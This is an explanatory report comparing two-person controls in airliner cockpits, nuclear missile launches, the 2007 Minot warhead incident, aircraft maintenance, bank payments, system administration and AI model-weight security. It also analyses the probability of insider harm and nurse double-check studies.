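| 27 March 2015 | Two authorised people at all times | If the airline takes equivalent measures against the risks it has identified |
| 21 July 2016 | None | If the airline's own risk assessment supports it |
| 18 May 2026 | Two authorised people at all times | If the airline demonstrates equal safety and the national authority accepts this |

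EASA gives several reasons for the reversal. When a pilot alone in the cockpit collapses, the aircraft may fly for a long time with nobody monitoring it, and the crew may lose control even with modern equipment. An EU-funded research project found that reinforced doors can add to the danger when a pilot is incapacitated, and that a second person in the cockpit reduces it. EASA also reviewed experience in countries that require two people in the cockpit and at European airlines that had adopted the practice voluntarily. It concluded that any risks the practice had introduced did not outweigh the risk of a crew member being unable to get back into the cockpit.

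That conclusion bears directly on the objections of 2017 and 2018. It rests on stronger evidence than the BDL's comparison of hijackings and suicides, because it draws on airlines that used the procedure. But EASA published no counts of distracted pilots, bumped switches or attempts to rush an open door, so outsiders cannot check how large the margin is. EASA also said the practice works provided that airlines choose and train the crew properly and have sound procedures.

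Another EASA study, completed in 2025 after three years of work, found too little evidence that airliners with one pilot could be as safe as those with two. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), the study found that today's cockpit technology could not adequately reduce risks such as incapacity, drowsiness and the absence of cross-checking. Passengers face the same risks when one pilot leaves the other alone for a toilet break, though only for a few minutes.

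ICAO's 1% rule allows each pilot a risk of incapacity of about one in a million per hour. Ten million toilet breaks of ten minutes each would leave pilots alone for about 1.7 million hours. If every pilot were at the limit, roughly one or two would become incapacitated while alone. Most pilots are healthier than the rule requires, so the real number is probably lower.

EASA now says the measure is meant to prevent a loss of control if a lone pilot is incapacitated, whereas in 2015 the main justification was guarding against malice. Yet EASA's list of four significant occurrences includes two deliberate crashes, LAM Mozambique and Germanwings, which account for all the deaths. The other two were the Lufthansa flight and a 2012 incident at the airline Transavia. Illness is more common than a deliberate dive, but so far the autopilot has usually given the crew time to recover from it. A deliberate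 dive is much more likely to kill everyone on board.

### What the second person has to do

Under the 2026 recommendation, the second person's first task is to operate the door until the absent pilot returns. They must also know when and how to raise the alarm, for example if the remaining pilot collapses or there is a fire in the cabin. They must not distract the pilot or touch the controls. Only a qualified flight crew member may sit in a pilot's seat, so an attendant normally uses a spare observer seat. This can be awkward when the pilot is only away briefly, because many of these seats have to be unfolded.

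EASA suggests that any trained attendant with more than twelve months' experience at the airline could do the job. The training should cover communication in the cockpit, avoiding distraction, emergency procedures, oxygen masks and what to do if a pilot is obviously incapacitated. Claros remarked in 2016 that crew often learned to open the cockpit door in a five-minute exercise and then forgot how. An attendant who cannot open the door would be of little use in an emergency.

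Several of the other details respond to the earlier objections:

- Pilots should give notice of a break and change places with the attendant quickly, so that the door is open for as short a time as possible.
- The most senior cabin crew should stay in the cabin, where they would have to manage an emergency.
- Airlines should name the moments when a pilot should not leave, such as the handover from one air traffic control centre to the next.
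- Airlines should also decide how the remaining pilot sets up the cockpit, including the use of the autopilot and the shoulder harness. A harness may keep an unconscious pilot from slumping onto the controls.

With suitable training, a third pilot, a flight engineer or an air marshal can serve as the second person instead of a member of the cabin crew. A third pilot is the best choice because none of the others could take over the flying, but most short flights do not carry one.

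EASA exempts operations on the ground, maintenance check flights and ferry flights, which move an aircraft without passengers. It also exempts aircraft whose cockpits have no spare seat and flights with fewer than two cabin crew. A lone pilot is just as likely to fall ill on those smaller flights, but they are exempt because a second person would have nowhere to sit or because the passengers would have nobody looking after them.

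An airline can still leave a pilot alone in the cockpit if it shows its national authority, in a documented risk assessment, that it achieves the same level of safety by other means. The assessment should cover the procedures for entering and leaving the cockpit, the level of automation, and how well the aircraft copes with unintended movements of the controls. These criteria suit incapacity better than those from 2016, because they deal with what happens after a pilot collapses. The airline must also now persuade the authority, whereas in 2016 it could rely on its own judgement.

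### What an attendant can and cannot prevent

A second person can protect against an insider by withholding approval, noticing what the insider is doing, stepping in or deterring them. A pilot can fly the plane without the approval of a flight attendant or a second pilot. But if the attendant operates the cockpit door, the pilot no longer decides alone who comes in. A hostile pilot would have to win the attendant over or use force to keep a colleague out.

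An attendant would notice a seizure at once, but could easily miss a deliberate act. On the Germanwings flight, the co-pilot began the descent by turning a knob to select a new altitude. Someone without a pilot's training might not find that unusual, and EASA's minimum training does not include how to recognise it. The attendant might realise something was wrong only when the captain asked to come in and the co-pilot ignored him.

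Even that could have been early enough. The Germanwings captain was probably back at the door in time to save the aircraft, and an attendant inside would have needed only to let him in. An attendant cannot correct the aircraft's path, but opening the door for a pilot who can may be nearly as good. This would help less if the remaining pilot attacked the attendant, or if he fought the returning captain for the controls as on the EgyptAir flight.

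Deterrence is the least certain benefit. An attendant's presence might have deterred some of the pilots who apparently waited until they were alone, though the Australian assessments were more doubtful. A rule also deters nobody if crews ignore it, as the LAM Mozambique crew did.

Some attackers do not wait until they are alone in the cockpit. In autumn 2026 a flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv and apparently tried to crash the aircraft, according to Israeli officials cited in Al-Monitor's *How airlines try to make sure pilots are safe to fly* (2026). The aircraft dropped 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. The captain needed hospital treatment for his injuries, but he and some of the passengers subdued the co-pilot, and the aircraft landed safely in Saudi Arabia. The flight met EASA's recommendation when the attack began, because two pilots were in the cockpit.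 Airline executives interviewed for *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026) acknowledged that such a pilot is hard to guard against.

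## Two-person controls in weapons, maintenance, banking and computing

Either pilot can fly an airliner without the other's consent, so if one turns hostile, the other has to take back the controls. Missile forces, aircraft mechanics, banks and computing departments use other designs, which either require two people to act together or have one person do the work and another check it before it takes effect.

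These controls differ most in what happens when the second person does nothing. A missile crew cannot launch if one of its two officers refuses to act, but an aircraft may still take off if an inspector forgets to check a repair.

### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman is an American nuclear missile that stands in an underground silo, miles from the officers who control it. They work in pairs in a buried launch control centre. One such centre, Delta-01 in South Dakota, controlled ten missiles during the Cold War and is now a historic site. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how its crew would have launched them:

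1. A coded order comes over a loudspeaker. Both officers check it and must agree that it is genuine.
2. They open a small red safe that holds two launch keys. Each officer put a personal padlock on it at the start of the shift, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, so neither can get at the keys alone.
3. Each officer takes a key to a separate console. The commander reads out a series of codes, and the deputy verifies and repeats them.
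4. They turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
5. Another launch centre, or a command aircraft, sends its own "vote" to launch.

Today's Minuteman III crews follow much the same procedure. A photograph in Malmstrom Air Force Base's *MAF life* (2015) shows a launch-code safe that has two locks and takes both officers to open. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button* that the crew must turn a key and three other switches at the same time, which takes four hands.

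All this produces only one vote, and a missile needs votes from two separate crews. This is threshold approval, in which any k of n authorised parties must agree, such as any two of five. Wiese notes that other crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, which avoids the usual drawback of joint control. An officer who refuses to turn a key can keep that crew from voting but may not prevent the launch. An unauthorised launch would take at least four people.

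Crew members take turns sleeping, according to Airman's *In Silent Alert* (2013), and the one who stays awake still cannot launch alone. Preventing sabotage requires more attention, because a sleeping officer could neither notice a problem nor respond to it. At Delta-01, a yellow line on the floor marked the start of a "no-lone zone". Anyone who crossed it needed a companion or observer who could detect erratic behaviour or sabotage, according to the National Park Service's *History of Minuteman Missile Sites*. Both officers carried pistols and were allowed to shoot to prevent sabotage or an unauthorised launch.

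Bored colleagues also learned to break rules together. Some former officers told the National Park Service that crews had tapped into the radio system to listen to football. Once, an officer at another launch centre agreed to answer an unannounced radio check in a colleague's place so the colleague could listen to a game. Nobody came close to launching anything, but the episode shows how easily a friend can defeat a voice check over the radio, which relies on officers' loyalty in a way that the distance between the launch switches does not.

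Getting into a silo also took two teams, each with its own combination. According to the National Park Service, a security escort obtained a code from a controller, opened an outer lock and raised a five-ton hatch, which took several minutes. Only then could the head of the maintenance team reach another lock and enter a separate combination. That released a heavy plug, which sank slowly to open the way in. The plug took about as long to open as an armed team needed to arrive from Delta-01, up to 15 minutes away, so even an intruder with both combinations would have had to wait while the guards were on their way. Such a delay is practical for honest mechanics, but not for pilots in an emergency.

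The two-person controls took up working time. On most trips, crews spent more than half the day driving and getting in and out of silos. Since neither team could open or close a site alone, one team's delay held up both. Trips could last 16 hours, and crews that ran over their safety limit had to stay overnight at the nearest launch control facility, such as Delta-01.

### Code locks and personnel screening

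Two keys protect against one rogue officer, but not against a group of officers who agree to launch. Code locks guard against such a group by requiring a code that no one at the site has. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, missile crews need a code from outside to launch a missile, and submarine and bomber crews need a similar code. A permissive action link is a lock on a weapon or its launch system that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without the right code. Some weapons can also destroy critical parts of themselves if they detect tampering, but not every weapon has all these features.

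In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The government worried that an ally, an invading army or a renegade general might otherwise use the weapons. Military leaders had long resisted the locks, partly because a malfunction might disable the weapons in a crisis.

Bruce Blair, a nuclear security expert and former Minuteman officer, said that commanders were so worried about missing codes that they set the Minuteman code to eight zeros, and that the launch checklist showed this setting until 1977. The Air Force told a committee of Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile. Both statements could be true, since the code could have been set to zeros but never used. If Blair was right, the code gave no protection against the crews, who knew it, and the only safeguards left were the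 keys and the votes.

The armed forces also screen the people who hold the keys. Before someone starts nuclear duties, officials carry out a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the person's file, a check of qualifications and an interview. They repeat the evaluation periodically. The Air Force wants to exclude people who might launch without an order and, as Wiese explains, people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

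Screening has missed dangerous people. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) summarises Abrams's 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which then held 1,700 nuclear weapons. About a fifth of the base's 5,000 service members had passed the reliability programme. In one year, certified members were responsible for a suicide, a murder-suicide and two murders. Certification therefore did not guarantee stability, though these cases do not show that any of those members would have misused a weapon.

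Missile bases also check for coercion by requiring everyone who enters a missile site to affirm that they are not under duress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Field Vigilance*. This gives a frightened officer a chance to raise the alarm. This check would not have helped much in the Northern Bank robbery, where both managers had reason to lie because the gang held their families.

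### Harold Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer with a distinguished record in Vietnam, was training to join a Minuteman missile crew when he asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. He appealed, but a board of inquiry upheld the discharge. The Air Force argued that he did not need to know whether a launch order was lawful. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) calls Hering's question the "Forbidden Question" and credits him with exposing a flaw in the system.

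The flaw in the two-person rule is that it binds the crew but not the person who gives the order. Two officers can establish that a message is authentic, but they cannot use their codes to judge the president's state of mind. The president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and military advisers must transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The 2020 edition adds that neither those advisers nor Congress need agree.

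This arrangement has arguments in its favor. An enemy may be less likely to attack if it expects certain retaliation, and a missile can cross the world in half an hour, which leaves little time for a vote. A crew underground also has less information than the president and could easily be wrong to refuse. Hering himself said he would have obeyed but wanted to know what checks existed higher up. However, a general who dealt with his case recalled him hedging.

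These arguments are weaker when the United States has not been attacked. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, distinguishes an unauthorised launch, which past reforms tried to prevent, from an unwise first strike, which current reform proposals address. A first strike usually leaves more time for a second opinion. Adding junior officers with keys would not provide one, because they all have a duty to obey the same person. A rule can restrain that person only if it requires the agreement of someone who is free to refuse.

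### Six warheads leave Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without its crew knowing. The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles between the bases on six-missile racks called pylons. Staff at Minot were supposed to remove the warheads first.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a late change of plan. Maintenance staff decided to send a different pylon because some of its missiles' parts were closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan, but the documents that crews used each day still listed the original pylon, whose missiles had their warheads inside. A missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without. Four groups should still have caught the error:

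- The breakout crew, which opens the storage building, was supposed to verify every weapon before any other work began. This should have taken about 45 minutes. The crew did not do it properly, and the convoy crew was already connecting the trailer.
- The convoy crew was supposed to verify the payload before towing the missiles away, but did not.
- The crew chief at the aircraft was supposed to verify it again before accepting the load, but did not.
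- The aircrew was supposed to check every missile. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008), an officer inspected only one of the two pylons, and it was the harmless one.

Nobody knew the warheads were missing for 36 hours. The bomber stood on the ramp at Barksdale for nine of those hours before a crew came to unload it. That crew followed the procedure and found the warheads, so the procedure worked when people used it.

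Four groups failed together partly because they all thought they were handling missiles without warheads, which made a careful look seem pointless. This is a common-mode failure, since one wrong assumption weakened every check. Each group may also have relied on the others, though the Defense Science Board did not establish that.

The checks had been getting weaker for years. Crews had once marked harmless pylons with orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. Some crews did not take the checklist instruction to "verify which payload is installed" to mean looking at the missile. The Air Force had also stopped requiring bomber crews to compare serial numbers and sign a document each time weapons changed hands, though it kept that rule for the warheads of land-based missiles. Outside inspectors did not notice, and Minot had passed all its previous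 inspections. The retired general who led the Defense Science Board's study told senators that those inspections had become too limited to show whether a unit was ready.

The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back the signatures and serial numbers. Someone has to go up to a missile to read its number, whereas a crew can tick a box from across the room. The board also recommended keeping nuclear weapons out of buildings that hold other missiles, and the Air Force adopted this rule. Separate storage may be the better safeguard, because a tired or careless crew cannot pick up the wrong pylon when it is in another building.

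The handbook's two-person rule would not have been enough by itself at Minot. Like the IAEA, the Department of Defense requires two people who know the task well enough to recognise a wrong act. Several trained people were present at every stage at Minot, but nothing physically prevented the missiles from moving on to the next group when one group failed to look.

### Inspecting another mechanic's work

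Airlines face a similar problem with repairs. A mechanic can leave a fault that nobody notices until the aircraft is in the air, and the pilots cannot inspect most of the work.

American rules require an airline to list the jobs that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, and to have an inspector check each one. The Federal Aviation Regulations forbid anyone to carry out one of these inspections "if he performed the item of work required to be inspected". The inspector must have suitable training and authorisation, and must answer to an inspection department while doing the check. Only a supervisor in that department, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can overrule the inspector.

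European rules require a method of catching errors after any critical maintenance task. EASA's guidance describes an independent inspection by a qualified person who did not do the work. If unforeseen circumstances leave only one qualified person available, that person may reinspect their own work. An airline cannot use this exception merely because it failed to schedule a second person. Small organisations could sensibly copy the exception, because it permits urgent work without making solitary checking routine.

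A crash in 2003 showed that an inspection can satisfy the rule and still miss a mistake. Two nights before the accident, a mechanic in West Virginia adjusted the cables that control the elevators on a small Air Midwest airliner. He had never done the job on that type of aircraft, so an inspector was training him. They skipped several steps of the procedure, including one that would probably have revealed that the elevators could no longer move far enough to push the nose down. The same inspector then approved the work.

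The aircraft made several flights without trouble. On 8 January it took off from Charlotte, North Carolina, with a heavy load too far towards the tail. The nose rose steeply, the pilots could not bring it down, and all 21 people aboard died. The inspector had not adjusted the cables himself, but he had helped decide how to do the job, so he was checking his own judgement when he inspected the result.

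### Entering and releasing a payment

Many banks and companies divide a payment between two employees. One enters the recipient and the amount, and the other compares them with an invoice or instruction and releases the money. Bankers often call these employees the maker and the checker. The payment software can stop the user account that entered a payment from also releasing it, so if the checker forgets a payment, it is delayed rather than sent unchecked. This makes the control stronger than the inspections at Minot, although the two people still work one after the other.

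Dixon, a small city in Illinois, lacked this separation. Its comptroller, Rita Crundwell, stole about $53.7 million over two decades. She could write the city's cheques, kept its accounts and handled its bank statements. She moved public money into an account she had opened in the city's name and spent it on herself, including on a large horse-breeding business. In 2011, while she was away on a long holiday, a colleague asked the bank for all the city's statements and noticed the account. A second signature on each cheque might have stopped her much sooner. Compulsory holidays, during which someone else must do the work, are a cheaper protection for an office with few staff, but they expose a theft only after it has begun.

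A second approval protects against stolen passwords only if the thief cannot get into both people's accounts in the same way. In February 2016 hackers entered the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent 35 orders to transfer nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Swift, the network that carries such orders between banks, later warned its members that attackers in cases of this kind had obtained valid credentials for staff who could create, approve and submit messages. The software processed the Bangladesh orders as if one employee had created them and another had approved them. Most of the transfers failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines, and thieves laundered much of it through casinos.

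Two employees can also agree to steal. Schouten cites a 1990 report by Hoffman and colleagues on 62 insider crimes outside the nuclear industry. Money was the motive in 92 per cent of the cases where insiders conspired with each other and 68 per cent of those where an insider acted alone. A thief can offer an accomplice a share of the money, but someone acting out of anger or despair has less to offer. A bank therefore has more reason than an airline to worry about collusion and to change which employees work together.

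### System administrators and model weights

A system administrator runs an organisation's computers and can often read or copy almost anything on them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as an administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators. An administrator would not be able to gain access to sensitive material without a second person.

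The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the NSA had not consistently secured its server racks and had not extended two-stage login checks to all high-risk users. An administrator who can open a rack alone may be able to remove a disk without a colleague's approval, even if the software requires approval. The report did not show that anyone had done this.

Administrators are also well placed to create ways around controls. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insider computer sabotage in which most of the saboteurs created access routes unknown to their organisations. A two-person rule protects only the routes it covers. If one administrator can change the rule or create a second account for themselves, that person can in effect decide alone.

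AI companies have begun to use similar controls to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies a powerful model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It listed more than 100 controls, including two-party authorisation for access to the weights, so that one employee's stolen login should not be enough to reach them. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Weights fill very large files, so a low limit gives security staff more time to notice and stop a theft, as the slow plug did in the missile silo.

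Anthropic's policy at the time excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard had to withstand. These insiders included employees with access to systems that process the model weights. Two-party authorisation still makes theft by such an employee harder. But an employee who has a legitimate reason to ask for access may misuse it after a colleague approves the request, because the colleague may not see how the access is used.

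### The designs compared

The strongest controls in the table block the action until the second person agrees, so they do not rely on people remembering to check. They also prevent the people they restrain from changing that requirement. The second person's competence matters most where the action goes ahead unless they notice a problem.

| Design | Joint or sequential | Competence of the checker | What enforces it | Speed of harm | Can people undo it? | Who can override |
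|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cockpit | Neither: each pilot can act alone | Fully qualified pilot | Training and procedure | Seconds to minutes | Only if a pilot regains control in time | Either pilot |
| Minuteman launch | Joint within a crew, with a second crew's vote | Trained launch officer | Padlocks, distant switches and an outside code | About half an hour from launch to impact | No | Other crews can outvote a refusal |
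| Missile movement at Minot, 2007 | Sequential | Trained handlers and aircrew | Checklists | Hours or days | Yes, if someone finds the warheads safely | In practice, any group that skipped its check |
| Aircraft maintenance | Sequential | Qualified inspector who did not do the work | Regulation and a signature | May stay hidden for several flights | Yes, before the fault causes a crash | Inspection supervisor or a senior manager over both departments |
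| Bank payment | Sequential | Employee who can compare the payment with an invoice | Payment software | Minutes to days | Sometimes, if a bank stops the transfer | Anyone who can assign both roles to one person |
| NSA system administration | Joint access | Second authorised person | Login controls and locked equipment | Minutes | No, once secrets are public | Potentially an administrator who controls the access rules |
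| AI model weights at Anthropic, 2025 | Approval before access | Second authorised person | Access controls and limits on outgoing data | Slower because of the data limits | No, once a thief has a copy | Not stated in the company's announcement |

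## How much a second check adds

Requiring two people makes a harmful act less likely, but it also means one person's absence can stop honest work. Simple probability can estimate both effects. Suppose a software project has five maintainers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming harmful over the coming year, either by turning malicious or by losing control of their account to a thief. The 1 per cent is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure. Suppose too that the chances are independent, so one maintainer becoming harmful doesn't change the chance that another will.

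### The arithmetic of access

If any of the five can publish a release alone, the project is safe only while all five are harmless. Each has a 99 per cent chance of staying harmless, so the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 per cent. That leaves a 4.9 per cent chance that at least one of them can do harm.

If two named people must both agree, both would have to be harmful. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent.

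If any two of the five must agree, there are ten possible pairs, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of being harmful. That comes to about 0.1 per cent. (The exact figure is 0.098 per cent, because this shortcut counts a group of three harmful people more than once.)

Now suppose each maintainer is absent 20 per cent of the time, at random. Two named people are both present 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they cannot publish for the other 36 per cent. A group that needs any two of its five members cannot publish when nobody is present (0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent of the time) or when exactly one person is (5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.64 per cent), a total of 0.67 per cent.

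| Who must agree | Chance that harmful people can act | Share of time when too few people are present |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| Two named people | 0.01% | 36% |
| Any two of five | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 5.8% |

On these assumptions, requiring approval from any two of five people is a good compromise. It carries a tenth of the risk of trusting one person and stops work far less often. Requiring two named people is ten times safer than that, but the project could not publish for a third of the year, and its members will be tempted to get round the rule. Either of the two could also do harm by refusing to approve an urgent repair, whereas in the group of five, four people would have to refuse to block it.

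### When people fail together

Multiplying the chances of failure works only if the failures are independent. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, warn that even machine parts rarely fail independently, since they may bear the same loads. A spare part still generally makes failure less likely, though by less than the multiplication suggests. People can also fail in both of the ways that Yellman (2006) distinguishes in *Redundancy in Designs*: one failure can set off another, or several can share an outside cause.

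One failure can set off another, as when a harmful maintainer recruits a colleague. Suppose the maintainer has a 10 per cent chance of persuading any given colleague to help. For two named people, the risk rises from 0.01 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. In the group of five, the maintainer has four colleagues to ask, and the risk rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. That is worse than trusting one person, though still better than letting any of the five act alone. The calculation assumes that nobody reports the approach. In practice, any colleague who is asked might report it, which gives larger groups some protection.

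Such conspiracies can be costly. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud against employers. Frauds by three or more people had a median loss almost six times that of frauds by one person. Groups may steal more because they can defeat controls that would stop a lone thief, or because large frauds need more people.

A shared outside cause can make a second check almost useless. One convincing fake login page might fool both maintainers, just as one gang coerced both managers at the Northern Bank. If an event that compromises both members of a pair has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, their joint risk is at least 0.5 per cent, which is fifty times the figure for independent people, even if both are completely honest.

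One person may also hold two accounts. Software that tallies approvals counts them as two maintainers, but the risk for the pair goes back up to 1 per cent. If one person controls two of the five accounts in the larger group, the risk there also rises, from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. Adding more approvers does not help unless somebody checks that they are different people.

Absences are also correlated. Maintainers in the same country take the same public holidays, so a group of five may have nobody available for several days in late December, even if it has plenty of people the rest of the year.

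The arithmetic also assumes that an honest second person will recognise a harmful request and refuse it.

### Two nurses and one dose

If one checker notices 70 per cent of errors, and a second checker of equal skill works independently, the two would together miss 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) and catch 91 per cent. A third independent checker would raise the total to 97.3 per cent. Cymek (2024) gives this example in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, but cautions that people who share a task are rarely independent.

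Hospitals have measured the value of a second check better than most workplaces. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, and researchers can compare the dose with the patient's chart. The second check may be independent, meaning the second nurse doesn't know the first nurse's result, or primed, meaning the first nurse has already said what the second should find. If the first nurse names the wrong drug while handing over the syringe, the second may read the label expecting that name.

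For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Johanna Westbrook of Macquarie University and her colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and explicitly barred the nurses from telling each other the details. Only 36 (1.0 per cent) received an independent check. A further 3,296 (92.5 per cent) received a primed check, in which one nurse told the other details, and the remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

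A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked looked for errors, defined broadly as any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 35 per cent reduction in the odds to a 21 per cent increase. The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit from primed checks, and it provides almost no evidence about independent ones.

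Nurses also double-checked 416 doses when the policy did not require it. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 among similar doses that only one nurse checked, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for these checks. Perhaps they asked when something specific worried them, which gave their colleague a reason to look carefully.

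Each double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses, excluding the time it took to find a colleague. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, nurses skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, a lack of colleagues or a belief that the risk is low, and a recorded check may not have been independent.

Earlier research also offers little support for double checking. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed thirteen studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. Only three of them reported whether and how they distinguished primed from independent checks. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with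 double checks and 2.98 with single checks. Its authors doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient in a scenario with deliberate errors. Seven of the 21 pairs who had to double-check found the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks. Double-checking helped, but most pairs in both groups missed the errors. In some cases the first nurse voiced a correct concern and the second talked them out of it with false reassurance.

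### Independent checks under test

In March 2026 Westbrook's team published a randomised simulation trial in which nurses did check independently. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions. Each pair prepared some medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in a random order. The researchers planted errors among the medicines, which gave the nurses 640 chances to detect one.

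Single checks caught 66.3 per cent of the errors, and independent double checks caught 77.7 per cent. The double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

If two checks at 66.3 per cent were fully independent, both would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4 per cent, of the errors and together they would catch 88.6 per cent. The actual gain was 11.4 percentage points instead of 22.3, so the second nurse delivered about half the benefit that the arithmetic predicts. The same calculation for each level of experience shows where the benefit was lost:

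| Nurses | Single check | Two checks, if fully independent | Double check, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

Experienced nurses came close to the prediction. Early-career nurses did slightly worse with a double check than alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The predictions are rough because they assume both nurses in a pair were equally good, and some pairs may have mixed experience levels.

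Social loafing probably explains part of the gap. Early-career nurses detected 26 per cent more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. They may have relied on a colleague to catch what they missed, or felt less confident beside a more senior nurse.

But some of the gap could arise without any loafing, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose a nurse catches 95 per cent of the easy errors and 37.6 per cent of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. The average is 66.3 per cent, as in the trial. Two nurses who tried their hardest and never spoke would catch 99.8 per cent of the easy errors but only 61.1 per cent of the hard ones, or 80.4 per cent overall. That is much closer to the measured 77.7 per cent than to 88.6 per cent. Difficulty acts as a shared cause, because an error that is hard for one nurse to catch tends to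 be hard for the other too.

Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring so many double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She says that nurses in the trial were 10 per cent less likely to catch an error when working in pairs. That figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, since pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone. Her argument about practicality is stronger, because nurses told the researchers that independent checks weren't feasible on busy wards. She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks and saw no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children. A five-year British programme described by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR, 2025) is testing whether hospitals can cut double checks without harming more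 patients.

### When people make less effort

Laboratory experiments suggest that loafing depends on how an organisation divides the work. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants watched an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be assessed each found 25 per cent fewer failures than people who worked alone, and the combined results of two people were no better than those of one. When team members expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the team did better than an individual.

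Cymek reviews two aviation studies in which two-person crews detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. The researchers suspected that people made less effort when working in pairs, but did not measure effort directly. A colleague who watches the same instruments at the same time as the pilot may therefore add less than a second person who inspects something separately.

Her own experiments tested people who worked one after the other. Participants searched for the letter E in blurred images made to resemble mammograms. In the first experiment, neither person could see the other's findings. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets. Teams of two found 71 per cent, somewhat more than the roughly 64 per cent expected if the two searched independently. Each condition had only about 20 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign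 of loafing.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see marks that they believed a colleague had made. They spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for the first inspectors. Yet teams found 67 per cent of the targets in the final block of images, where the supposed colleague had marked none. Priming did less harm here than the hospital evidence might suggest. This may be partly because the marks pointed to possible problems without implying that the rest of the image was clear, whereas a nurse who announces the expected dose implies that there is no problem to find.

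This favours having two people check separately, each recording their findings under their own name. A project should be more wary of asking several people to keep an eye on the same thing.

### Sagan's warning and Bunn's reply

In his article on nuclear guards, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan used aircraft engines to explain common-mode failure. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures would destroy the other engines. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces the passage.

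Suppose each engine had a 4 per cent chance of failing destructively and bringing down the aircraft, and a 6 per cent chance of merely stopping, far worse odds than for real engines. An aircraft with one engine would crash 10 per cent of the time. With two engines, the chance that at least one fails destructively is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, and the chance that both merely stop is 0.06², or 0.4 per cent, so the total risk falls to 8.2 per cent. With three engines it rises to 11.5 per cent, because the added risk of destructive failure outweighs the benefit of another spare. Similarly, each additional maintainer who can publish alone provides a spare but is also another person who could do damage.

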